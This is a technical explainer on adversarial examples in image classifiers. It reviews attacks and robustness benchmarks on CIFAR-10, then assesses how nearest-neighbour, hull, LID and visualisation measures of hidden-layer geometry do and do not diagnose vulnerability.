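# Nearest Neighbours and Class Manifolds as Diagnostics of Adversarial Vulnerability

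## What are adversarial examples, hidden representations and class manifolds?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network change its prediction. Researchers have known of the effect for more than a decade but have not found a way to remove it. They know it mostly from image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list.

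CIFAR-10 is a standard test collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, including cat, dog, ship and truck. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels and is stored as 3,072 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. An ordinary network labels a photograph of a cat correctly. An attacker then changes each number by at most eight steps, about 3% of the scale, choosing each direction to make the network mislabel the picture. A person still sees the same cat, but the network now labels it "dog". RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks built to resist such attacks, includes one ordinary network for comparison. That network labels 94.78% of unaltered test pictures correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker can change them this much.

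The same network processes two almost identical pictures, so the tiny difference between them must have grown large enough to change the label somewhere between input and output. One way to look for where this happens is to compare the intermediate numbers the network computes for each picture with those for the training pictures, and see which pictures, and which class, have similar numbers.

### Layers, representations and the linear head

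A classifier of this kind is a stack of layers. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, which proposed a search for similar training examples at every layer, write the network as a chain of functions:

f(x) = f_{l−1}( … f₁( f₀(x) ) … )

Each layer takes the previous layer's output, combines its numbers using learned weights and applies a non-linear step. The resulting vector of activations is the layer's representation of the network's input, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš, 2022) studies a CIFAR-10 network in which three blocks of image filters feed a layer of 256 units, so just before the output every picture is a point in 256 dimensions.

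The last layer, the linear head, turns that penultimate representation h into one score per class. For class c it holds a weight vector w_c and an offset b_c, and computes

z_c = w_c · h + b_c.

The network predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax converts the scores into probabilities, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k). Because the scores are linear in h, the points where two classes have equal scores form a flat surface. An attack on the picture succeeds when it moves h across such a surface.

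The head doesn't use the training pictures in this last calculation, although they shaped its weights earlier. It only compares h with a set of flat boundaries. A representation can therefore lie among those of cats and still fall on the dog side of a boundary. How often this happens is an empirical question, and much of the value of neighbour measurements depends on the answer.

Papernot and McDaniel reason that since the altered picture starts out in the correct class, some layer must move its representation out of that class. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish which layer does this or how abruptly. Pócoš and colleagues suggest three possibilities. The representation could drift slowly away from the correct class, jump away suddenly at some hidden layer, or stay in the right place and be misclassified by the last layer.

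### Norms, budgets and attacks

The size of a perturbation is usually measured with a norm, which assigns a single number to δ, the list of changes to the input. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one input value, L2 is straight-line distance, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size of δ that an attack may use in the chosen norm. For CIFAR-10, the most common choice is an L∞ budget of 8/255, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which corresponds to the eight steps in the cat example.

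The choice of norm changes what kind of perturbation comes out. Pócoš and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with four methods, each designed to keep one norm small, and measured the average result in all four:

| Attack, and the norm it limits | Pixels changed (L0) | Sum of changes (L1) | Straight-line distance (L2) | Largest change (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-by-pixel search (L0) | 9.78 | 10.01 | 2.19 | 0.81 |
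| Carlini-Wagner variant (L1) | 66.34 | 1.97 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 428.98 | 3.85 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| PGD (L∞) | 1,022.81 | 76.83 | 1.46 | 0.03 |

The pixel search changes about ten pixels almost completely, while PGD changes practically all 1,024, each by an amount too slight to notice. Both fool the network, but there is no reason to expect them to change its hidden representations in the same way from layer to layer.

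The experiments on closeness to a class repeatedly use three attacks. All three use the gradient of a chosen quantity with respect to the input, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise or lower that quantity.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full permitted size in the direction that raises the loss L, the measure of error that training drives down: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)), where y is the correct label.
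- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, and after each one pulls the result back inside the budget.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that succeeds, by minimising ‖δ‖₂ + c · g(x + δ), where g is a penalty for failing to fool the network and c sets its weight.

PGD usually perturbs an input by nearly the maximum allowed amount, even when a fraction of that would have changed the label, so it can move the representation far past the decision boundary. Carlini-Wagner penalises larger perturbations, so it tends to stop just past the boundary. When a study finds adversarial examples deep within the wrong class, or barely outside the right one, the result may reflect the attack as much as the network. Attacks also differ in whether they aim for any wrong label (untargeted) or a particular one (targeted).

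### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the fraction of test images for which no perturbation within the size limit produces a wrong label. Researchers can't test every perturbation, so they run the strongest attacks they have and measure the fraction of images the model still classifies correctly. This fraction is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors.

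Strong attacks can reduce a network's accuracy far more than weak ones. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports an image network with 97.88% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, which falls to between 52.04% and 0.00% under attack, depending on the attack and its settings. To make results comparable, most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a combination of two refined versions of PGD and two attacks of other designs, FAB and Square.

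Even AutoAttack can overestimate a defence's robustness. Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the network harder to fool, which is called gradient masking. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a defence that had done well against AutoAttack and whose perturbations looked meaningful to people, which many had taken as a good sign. A stronger adaptive attack showed that its robustness was not high. Because AutoAttack can miss such weaknesses, RobustBench lists a "best known" robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure and invites outsiders to lower it.

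That second column matters for the current record on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The highest AutoAttack score on the leaderboard is 75.28%, from a method called MeanSparse, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists it as the best. But a stronger attack has brought MeanSparse down to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network now in first place. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a network that is not on the leaderboard, and no stronger attack is known to have lowered that figure. The best current level is therefore just under 75%. Work from 2026 has not raised it. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports 72.03% with a smaller network of the same family. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026)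 reports about 50% for a small network with a training method that takes little compute.

All of these networks owe their robustness mainly to adversarial training, which means training on inputs that an attack has perturbed to raise the loss. In symbols, the weights θ solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximization is an attack, usually ten steps of PGD, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the examples the attack finds. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network at the top of the leaderboard. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they estimate that each training step takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one. They also used 300 million synthetic images. Bunzel finds that 96 defended CIFAR-10 networks have, on average, 7.59 percentage points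 lower ordinary accuracy than undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

Perfect robustness at this budget is probably not a sensible goal. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate that the accuracy of adversarially trained networks on attacked images levels off near 90%, however much data and computing the training gets. In a small test, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some of the perturbations against a robust network had changed what the picture appeared to show. Attacks on ordinary networks are typically invisible, as in the cat example, but the 8/255 limit does not guarantee this.

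### Three things called a class manifold

In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth surface that can be curved and have many dimensions. Writers on adversarial examples use "class manifold" more loosely, to mean any of at least three different sets.

One kind of class manifold is the set of natural images of a class, such as all the photographs that people would call cats. It lies in pixel space, and its membership does not depend on any network.

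"Class manifold" can also mean the cloud of representations that a class's images produce at a given layer. Pócoš and colleagues use the term this way, and this sense is the most useful for looking inside a network. The cloud lies in the space of activations, so it depends on the network and differs at every layer. In practice, researchers have only a finite set of training points, and they must decide how to fill the gaps between them before they can measure a distance to the manifold.

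Salvatore and colleagues study a third object, the set of all inputs, natural or not, that the network assigns to a given class with probability above 0.9. They call it a perceptual manifold, but this report calls it the confident region to keep it distinct from the other two. It also lies in pixel space, but the network's output alone determines which inputs belong to it. Much of the region consists of images with no recognisable content. Pócoš and colleagues, for example, generated patterns resembling random noise that their networks assigned to a chosen class with at least 95% confidence. An image can therefore lie in the confident region for "frog" without looking like a frog. The confident region also has far more dimensions than the set of natural images, which Salvatore and colleagues believe is why adversarial examples exist.

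The confident region can also exclude natural images. Robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60 to 70% on test images they classify correctly, so many ordinary cat images fall outside a robust network's cat region under the 0.9 threshold.

Even for a single network, whether the altered cat picture has left the class manifold depends on which sense of "class manifold" is meant. In pixel space, each of the picture's numbers is still within a few hundredths of its value in a natural cat image. If the network is confident enough in its mistake, the picture is also inside the confident region for "dog". Its representation may be near the cat cloud at one layer and near the dog cloud at another.

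### Four claims a measurement may support

Four different conclusions may follow from measuring how close a representation lies to the training points of each class, and evidence for one does not support the others.

An altered image's nearest neighbours may explain why the network misclassified it. If an altered cat's nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer are all dogs, the network has represented it roughly as it represents dogs, which would explain the wrong label. Papernot and McDaniel offer neighbours as explanations in this way. The explanation holds only if the neighbours agree with the wrong label, and they do not always. For attacks that minimise L1 or L2, Pócoš and colleagues often found more neighbours from the correct class, even near the last hidden layer. To show that the representation caused the error, one would also need to check that moving it back towards the cats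 restores the correct label.

Detecting perturbed inputs doesn't require explaining why they fool the model. A detector only needs those inputs to have unusual neighbours, for whatever reason. The relevant measures are the share of perturbed inputs it catches, the share of unaltered inputs it flags by mistake and, most importantly, its performance against an adaptive attack designed to give perturbed inputs normal-looking neighbours.

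A researcher may instead want to rank inputs by vulnerability before any attack. To use closeness to another class for this ranking, they would need to test whether closer inputs tend to have a smaller input margin, which is the size of the smallest input change that alters the prediction. A successful detector is little evidence of this, since it works on images that an attacker has already modified. The margin is also hard to measure, because an attack that finds a change of a certain size does not rule out a smaller one.

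Finally, the measurement may be used to show that one network is more robust than another. This requires many networks whose robust accuracy has been measured with strong attacks, and Salvatore and colleagues compare 18. A correlation across networks does not establish that the geometry causes the robustness, since adversarial training may change both. It also does not predict which pictures a given network will get wrong. Networks deliberately designed to have such geometry have done poorly on the leaderboard. Three entries whose titles mention clustering, manifold regularisation and a restricted hidden space label about 90% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 0.00%, 1.35% and 0.28% under AutoAttack.

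## How is closeness to a class measured inside a network?

At a given layer, a class is a set of training points, and the distance from a new point to that set has no single correct definition. Researchers use several measures, which can give different nearest classes. The nearest class can also differ from the one the network predicts.

For example, suppose a layer has only two units, so every representation is a pair of numbers. Class A has training points at (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0.2, 1), and class B has training points at (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2). A lies on the left and B on the right, with a wide gap between them.

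### Neighbours, hulls and centres

The simplest measure is a count. Pócoš and colleagues take adversarial examples that began in one class, o, and that the network now assigns to another, p. For each one they find the k nearest training points at a given layer and compute the neighbour ratio

k_o / k,

where k_o is the number of those points that belong to the original class. A ratio of 1 means that all the neighbours come from the correct class, and 0 means that none do. The search covers only training points of the two classes o and p, so the ratio can't reveal that a picture has moved close to a third class. It also gives a neighbour at the far edge of the group the same weight as one almost on top of the picture.

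The ratio builds on the method of Papernot and McDaniel, who search among all classes and at every layer. For each candidate label j, they count the neighbours that carry some other label and add up the counts:

α(x, j) = Σ over layers of (number of the k neighbours at that layer whose label is not j).

The method computes the same score for several hundred labelled pictures held out of training. The share of those pictures that score at least as high as the new picture is a p-value for label j. The label with the highest p-value becomes the prediction, and that p-value is its "credibility". Low credibility means that few training points support any label. Because the score is a sum over layers, it doesn't show at which layer the support disappeared.

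To measure a distance rather than a count, Pócoš and colleagues fill the gaps between a class's training points with the convex hull of the k members nearest to the picture, which is the set of all weighted averages of those members. The distance from a representation x to the hull is

min over α of ‖ Σ α_i x_i − x ‖₂, with every α_i ≥ 0 and Σ α_i = 1.

Measuring distance to a class's convex hull treats every point on a straight line between two members as part of the class. If the class is curved like a crescent or split into two clumps, some of the hull is empty space or even overlaps another class. All points inside the hull get a distance of zero, however close they are to its edge. Because k points span at most k − 1 dimensions, a hull of 20 points in a layer of 256 units has no thickness in at least 237 dimensions, and a new picture will almost never fall inside it.

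A cruder measure of closeness is the distance ‖h − μ_c‖₂ from a representation h to the class centre μ_c = (1/n) Σ h_i, the mean of the n training representations h_i of class c. The nearest-centre rule assigns h to the class for which this distance is smallest. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, apply this rule alongside the network's linear head and record how often the two give the same label. The distance to the centre doesn't account for the spread of the class, so a point one unit away could be well inside a scattered class or far outside a compact one.

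### A neighbour vote and a linear head are different rules

The table gives these measures for three positions in the plane, with k = 3.

| Point | Three nearest training points | Distance to hull of A / B | Distance to centre of A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 1) | A, A, A | 0.10 / 1.70 | 0.23 / 1.70 |
| (0.6, 1) | A, A, A | 0.40 / 1.40 | 0.53 / 1.40 |
| (1.3, 1) | B, A, B | 1.10 / 0.70 | 1.23 / 0.70 |

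A linear head whose boundary is the vertical line x = 0.5, with A on the left, labels all six training points correctly. A perturbation that moves a picture's representation from (0.3, 1) to (0.6, 1) changes the prediction from A to B. But the moved point's three nearest neighbours, nearest centre and nearest hull all still belong to A, so the training points around it don't explain the error.

Suppose instead that the boundary is at x = 1.5. This head also labels all six training points correctly. It assigns the point (1.3, 1) to A, although two of the point's three nearest neighbours are B and B's centre and hull are both closer than A's. If the picture is an A, the network is right even though most of the neighbours belong to the wrong class.

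The disagreement arises because a neighbour vote and a linear head are different rules. The head compares scores w_c · h + b_c, and training can put the boundary anywhere in the gap. The nearest-centre rule is a special case of such a head. Expanding ‖h − μ_c‖² and dropping the term ‖h‖², which is the same for every class, leaves a rule that picks the highest value of

μ_c · h − ½‖μ_c‖².

This is a linear head with w_c = μ_c and b_c = −½‖μ_c‖². In the plane its boundary is at about x = 1.03. The network's learned weights may differ from these, but after very long training the two rules tend to agree on training pictures. The boundary of a vote among neighbours is generally not flat, because it bends around individual training points.

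### How mixed are the classes?

The soft nearest neighbour loss describes a whole batch of points at once. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, use it to measure what they call entanglement, meaning how close points of the same class are compared with points of different classes. For b points x_i with labels y_i, it is

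−(1/b) Σ_i log [ Σ_{j≠i, y_j=y_i} exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/T) / Σ_{m≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_m‖²/T) ].

The fraction in brackets is the probability that a point has the same label as another point picked at random, with nearer points more likely to be picked. The loss is near zero when the labels almost always match, and it rises as the classes mix.

The temperature T sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. For the six points in the plane, the loss at T = 1 is about 0.08. As T grows without limit, the five other points become equally likely to be picked as a given point's neighbour. Two of those five are in the same class as the given point, so the loss approaches −log(2/5), or about 0.92, wherever the points lie. Frosst and colleagues search for the value of T that gives the lowest loss, so they don't have to choose one themselves.

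The loss can be just as low when a class forms several widely separated clumps as when it forms one compact cloud, provided that each clump is pure. It also gives no information about any single picture. Pócoš and colleagues computed the loss with the labels "altered" and "unaltered" instead of class labels. A high value then means that adversarial examples mix with ordinary test pictures, but it doesn't show which class they mix with. They left their CIFAR-10 network out of this measurement because the search for T was sometimes unstable at the large distances found in high-dimensional layers.

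### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is based on how fast the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. The volume of an m-dimensional ball is proportional to r^m, so if points are evenly spread, doubling the radius multiplies the number of points inside by 2^m. The dimension can therefore be calculated from the rate of growth. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) writes F(r) for the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of the point, and defines LID as the limit of r · F′(r) / F(r) as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) is proportional to r^m, this limit is exactly m.

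In practice they estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID ≈ −[ (1/k) Σ log(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹.

If k = 4 and the distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, dividing them by the largest gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The natural logarithms of these ratios are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their mean is −0.592, so the estimate is 1/0.592, or about 1.7. If the distances are instead 3.2, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the ratios are 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, and their logarithms are −0.223, −0.105, −0.051 and 0. The mean is −0.095, so the estimate is about 10.5. A high value means that the neighbours are nearly equidistant.

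The LID estimate depends only on the ratios between distances, so doubling all the distances leaves it unchanged. This distinguishes LID from measures of density. Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with two points that each have 50 neighbours at a mean distance of 0.19, but whose estimated LIDs are 1.53 and 4.36.

The formula for LID contains no class labels, so LID is not strictly a measure of closeness to a class. A picture of a cat can have the same LID whether its neighbours are cats or dogs. Ma and colleagues use LID because they expect a perturbation to push a picture off the surface on which its class lies and leave it with neighbours from several classes. Together, those neighbours should span more dimensions than any one class does.

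### Comparing a picture with its own perturbed version

The remaining two measures compare each representation with where it was before the attack. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, compute the normalised displacement

d_norm = (mean of ‖h_i^clean − h_i^adv‖₂) / (median distance between two clean points),

where "clean" means unaltered. Dividing by the median removes the network's overall scale, so that one can compare networks whose activations differ in size. They also compute neighbour recovery, which is the share of perturbed points whose own clean version is among their k nearest clean points:

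R_k = (1/n) Σ_i 1[ i is among the k clean points nearest to h_i^adv ].

They use k = 10 and 1,000 test pictures. A value of 1 means that every perturbed picture has stayed in its old neighbourhood.

Neither measure accounts for classes or the direction of movement. In the plane, the median distance between the six points is 2, so the step from (0.3, 1) to (0.6, 1) has a normalised displacement of only 0.15, but it crosses the boundary at x = 0.5. A move from (0, 0) to (0, 2) has a normalised displacement of 1 and leaves the prediction unchanged. A small displacement is reassuring only if the boundary is further away in the direction of the attack.

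### Layer, distance, k and sample size

All of these measures depend on choices that a study may mention only in passing.

Classes mix to different degrees at different layers. Frosst and colleagues found that, as an image network trained on CIFAR-10, the classes became more entangled at every layer of its last block except the final one. At an earlier layer, even an unaltered picture of a cat may have many pictures of dogs among its neighbours, so a low neighbour ratio there is hard to attribute to an attack unless one also knows the ratio for unaltered pictures. When Pócoš and colleagues measured average distances to each class, they included two such baselines, the original picture and a copy with random noise of the same size as the attack.

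Raw distances cannot be compared between layers of different widths, so Pócoš and colleagues measure distance in pixel space instead. At each layer, they project the adversarial example onto the hull of its nearest training points of any class and keep the weights α_i. They then blend the corresponding training pictures with those weights and measure how far the blended picture lies from the hulls of the two classes in pixel space. This gives all layers the same unit, but the final distance is a pixel-by-pixel distance between blends of pictures, and such distances are a poor guide to what pictures show.

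Changing the definition of distance can change which point is nearest. Pócoš and colleagues use straight-line distance for their hulls, while Papernot and McDaniel use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. By straight-line distance, the nearest training point to (0.6, 1) is (0.2, 1), in class A. By cosine similarity, it is (2, 2), in class B, because its direction differs from that of (0.6, 1) by only 14 degrees.

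The number of neighbours, k, sets how local the measurement is. For the point (1.3, 1), k = 1 gives a vote of one to none for B, k = 3 gives two to one, and k = 6 gives a tie because it includes every training point. If k is very small, one odd training picture can decide the result, and as k grows very large, the ratio moves towards the share of each class in the data. Papernot and McDaniel chose k = 75 after searching over possible values. Ma and colleagues chose 20 or 30, depending on the dataset, because those values detected attacks best.

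The share of the data that k neighbours represent depends on the number of points searched. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training pictures, so 75 neighbours are the closest one in 800. Ma and colleagues save computation by searching a random batch of 100 pictures, so their 20 neighbours are the closest one in five and can lie much further away. They acknowledge that the LID estimate is unstable on such small samples, and their detector improved when they used batches of 1,000. Papernot and McDaniel instead save computation with a hashing method that finds likely neighbours quickly but can miss some true ones.

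### Why distances lose contrast

In a space with many dimensions, the nearest point may be hardly nearer than the farthest. The squared distance between two points is a sum of one term per dimension. If the terms are roughly independent, the sum grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d, but its random variation grows only as √d. *PACE* (2026), a paper on tracing how cells develop, shows that the relative variation therefore shrinks as 1/√d. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points. In 300 dimensions, most are around 25 and none is below 20.

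Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general version. If the variance of the distance, relative to its mean, goes to zero as dimensions are added, then for any ε > 0 the probability that

d_max ≤ (1 + ε) · d_min

goes to 1, where d_min and d_max are the distances to the nearest and farthest data points. The dimensions don't have to be independent for this to happen. In simulations with a million evenly spread points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) tracks the related quantity (d_max − d_min) / d_min, called relative contrast, and warns that when it collapses, small disturbances can decide which item a search returns.

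Low contrast causes two problems for neighbour measurements. A little noise can change a point's nearest neighbours. Some points also become hubs, which are near neighbours of many others merely because they lie slightly closer to the middle of the data. *Prediction hubs* points out that a hub need not be meaningfully close to any of them. A training picture that keeps appearing as the "explanation" of unrelated errors may be a hub.

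Neighbours can still be informative in hidden layers despite the theorem. Beyer and colleagues describe two situations in which near and far points remain distinguishable. The data may have few underlying dimensions, like points on a flat sheet in a large space, or it may form tight clusters with the new point inside one of them. A trained classifier's last layers resemble the clustered case, so neighbours should be informative there for ordinary pictures. But an attacker may move a picture outside every cluster, and the choice of nearest cluster can then become as arbitrary as the choice of nearest point. Before relying on a neighbour's label, it's worth checking, as Beyer and colleagues recommend, that the nearest distance is much smaller than the average one.

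### Why two-dimensional plots are weak evidence

Many papers plot hidden representations as coloured clusters in two dimensions, usually with t-SNE or UMAP, which try to keep neighbours in the original space next to each other where possible. Pócoš and colleagues use UMAP to show adversarial examples lying among ordinary test images.

Such a plot is a poor guide to how well separated the classes are. t-SNE starts by turning the distances d_ij from each point i into shares,

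p_{j|i} = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_m exp(−d_im² / 2σ_i²),

where σ_i sets the width of the neighbourhood. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, which cancels. The plot stays the same, but if the constant is large, all the points are now almost equidistant. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this to prove that for any dataset with well-separated clusters there is another with almost no separation that produces exactly the same plots. The order of each point's neighbours is the same in both datasets, so what the plot fails to convey is the size of the gaps.

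Bergam and colleagues also prove that no t-SNE plot can show a point as an extreme outlier, however far it is from the rest of the data. In practice, t-SNE often drew distant points inside the clusters, so an adversarial example far from every class could appear to belong to one. In another test, they took 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall mean. The added point became a hub, the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. UMAP was less affected by one added point, but like t-SNE it gave nearly the same picture for strongly and weakly separated data, and very different pictures after tiny changes to nearly equidistant points.

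Better software can't remove the problem entirely. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, prove that for almost all patterns of neighbours among n points, keeping neighbours close and other points apart requires a number of dimensions that grows with log n, so a two-dimensional plot will misplace some points. Repeating the plot isn't a sufficient check either. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) finds that the clusters change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the plot is very stable even though it is fitting noise.

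Biologists, who use these plots to study cells, disagree about how much the distortion matters. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that it is so severe that the plots do more harm than good in exploring data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that the plots can still carry real information about neighbourhoods and classes, even though they don't preserve distances. Research on adversarial examples has little need to settle the dispute, because counting neighbours in the full space is easy and avoids the distortion.

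Neighbour recovery can differ greatly between a projection and the layer's full space. Ismalej and colleagues attacked an undefended MNIST network with FGSM at a budget of 16/255 and measured how many perturbed pictures still had their clean version among their ten nearest neighbours. The figure was 24.7% in the three-dimensional projection used for their main results, which was made with a related tool, M-PHATE, and 87.4% in the layer's own 64 dimensions.

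## What happens to a perturbed input's neighbours from layer to layer?

Papernot and McDaniel introduced Deep k-Nearest Neighbors partly to explain predictions. The method computes the score described above from the labels of the 75 nearest training pictures at each layer, but a person can also look at the pictures themselves. If the network mislabels a stop sign, a person can see which training pictures the network represents most like that sign, and at which layer the neighbours are no longer stop signs.

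Papernot and McDaniel also examined an ordinary mistake, in which a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, labelled a picture of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Other researchers had presented this as racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten nearest training pictures of basketball at the last hidden layer. Seven showed black players and three showed white players, and the ball was often in the air. After they cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest pictures in that class all showed white tennis players on a green background. They concluded that the ball had contributed to the first label, perhaps alongside skin colour.

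The neighbours alone would be weak evidence for that, because the search covered only the class the network had predicted and would have returned basketball players whatever had caused the label. The cropping is more informative, because the label changed when the part of the picture picked out using the neighbours was removed.

### Traffic signs under attack

Papernot and McDaniel searched all the classes for the neighbours of attacked pictures. Their clearest results come from traffic signs in 43 classes. The network had three layers of image filters followed by two fully connected layers, and it labelled 93.4% of unaltered signs correctly. At each layer they counted the different labels among a picture's 75 neighbours. The number fell towards the output for both attacked and unaltered signs, as expected if later layers group signs by class. But in the early layers, the attacked signs'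 neighbours had a wider mix of labels. They suggest that the perturbation creates a little ambiguity early on and each later layer magnifies it, so the neighbours gradually shift from the correct class to the wrong one.

A count of different labels doesn't measure that drift directly. Among 75 neighbours there might be 70 stop signs and five strays from five other classes, which is a mixed neighbourhood but not one that leans towards any particular mistake. Their own method in fact depends on the early neighbours staying mostly correct. When it combines the labels from all layers, it recovers some of the answers that the network gets wrong:

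| Attack on the traffic signs | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| Basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack, in the last row, fooled the network more often than the other two, but three-quarters of its pictures still had enough correct neighbours, summed over the layers, to restore the right label. The share was higher on handwritten digits (94.4%) and on photographs of house numbers (80.5%). Papernot and McDaniel noticed that fewer of these pictures' neighbours carried the label the network had predicted.

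They nevertheless concluded that, for every error, some layer must have moved the representation from the correct class towards the wrong one. They reasoned backwards from the output. Because the output is the wrong class, the last hidden representation, from which the network computes it, must have been typical of that class. The same reasoning applies to each earlier layer, back to the input, which belongs to the correct class by definition.

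*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) makes a similar argument for residual networks, where each block adds a correction to its input. The argument, which the paper calls heuristic, is that if images of one class follow similar paths through the blocks, an adversarial image has to leave its own class's path at some block and join another's.

### Four attacks on three small networks

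Pócoš and colleagues tested this picture with a wider range of attacks. They trained three networks, keeping them small to limit other influences on the results. The first had two fully connected layers of 128 units and labelled 98.0% of MNIST digits correctly. The second, also trained on MNIST, had two layers of 16 image filters and reached 98.9%. The third was the CIFAR-10 network described earlier, which reached 87.2%. For each network, they made about 12,000 adversarial examples with each of four attacks, one per norm, and counted any wrong label as a success.

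They first measured average distances on MNIST. As an attacked digit passed through the layers, it slowly moved away from the correct class and came closer to the class the network finally predicted. Before the attack, the digit was already closer to that class than to the other wrong ones. An untargeted attack apparently tends to push an image into whichever wrong class is nearest.

For the neighbour ratio, they chose, for each network, three pairs of correct and predicted class that had about 100 examples each. Each curve is based on about 100 pictures rather than 12,000. They don't report the value of k. Choosing pairs this way also favours classes that networks often confuse, such as 4 with 9 or 3 with 5 on MNIST. Neighbours from the two classes may be harder to separate in these pairs than in most others.

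In the first layers, most neighbours usually came from the correct class, whatever the attack. Later the attacks parted ways:

- With PGD, the neighbours changed sides almost completely. In the fully connected network and the CIFAR-10 network, nearly all of them came from the wrong class after several layers. In the small convolutional network on MNIST the reversal showed only at the end.
- With the L0 attack, the wrong class eventually had more neighbours, but only by a small margin.
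- With the two Carlini-Wagner attacks (L1 and L2), the correct class often kept its majority even near the last hidden layer.

The exact curves differed from one pair of classes to the next, although each attack followed the same broad trend.

The hull measurement, which compares blends of training pictures in pixel space, gave a similar ranking, with PGD again having the largest effect. The blends moved towards the predicted class gradually in the fully connected network and mostly in the last few hidden layers of the other two networks. The hull distances are measured pixel by pixel, so they are weaker evidence than the neighbour counts.

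A perturbed picture's neighbours can reverse late even if its representation moved early. If cats and dogs are thoroughly mixed at an early layer, a representation can move far and still have about the same proportion of cats and dogs around it. The neighbours can switch cleanly from one class to the other only once the network has separated the two. How early this happens depends on the data. Bečková's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Their Effect on Neural Networks in Classification Tasks*, describes earlier work by her group on fully connected networks and unaltered pictures. On MNIST the classes became less tangled from layer to layer, but on house numbers they became more tangled for two or three layers before they began to separate. Pócoš and colleagues don't report the neighbour ratio of unaltered pictures, and without it one can't tell late movement from late separation.

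### Confident labels far from the data

Pócoš and colleagues also ran the opposite test, using the confidently labelled noise images mentioned earlier. They made the noise either by choosing every pixel value at random or by drawing each one from the values that training pictures have at that position, then used PGD to adjust it slightly towards a chosen class. They had to choose the class because the networks otherwise classified much of the noise as a single class, "8" for MNIST and "frog" for CIFAR-10.

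These noise images behaved differently from adversarial examples. On the MNIST networks, the soft nearest neighbour loss showed that adversarial examples were well mixed with ordinary test images at most layers and separated slightly towards the end, with PGD examples separating first. The noise images were almost completely separate from the start and mixed only a little more in deeper layers. In the UMAP plots of all three networks, the noise images stayed apart from the real data at every layer but split into ten clusters, one for each class, in the last layers.

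So a network can be very confident about a representation that has no training data nearby. The linear head divides the whole space among its classes, including parts that pictures don't normally reach, and its confidence is high far from a boundary even where there is no data. The noise images show nothing, and we can't explain their labels from their neighbours.

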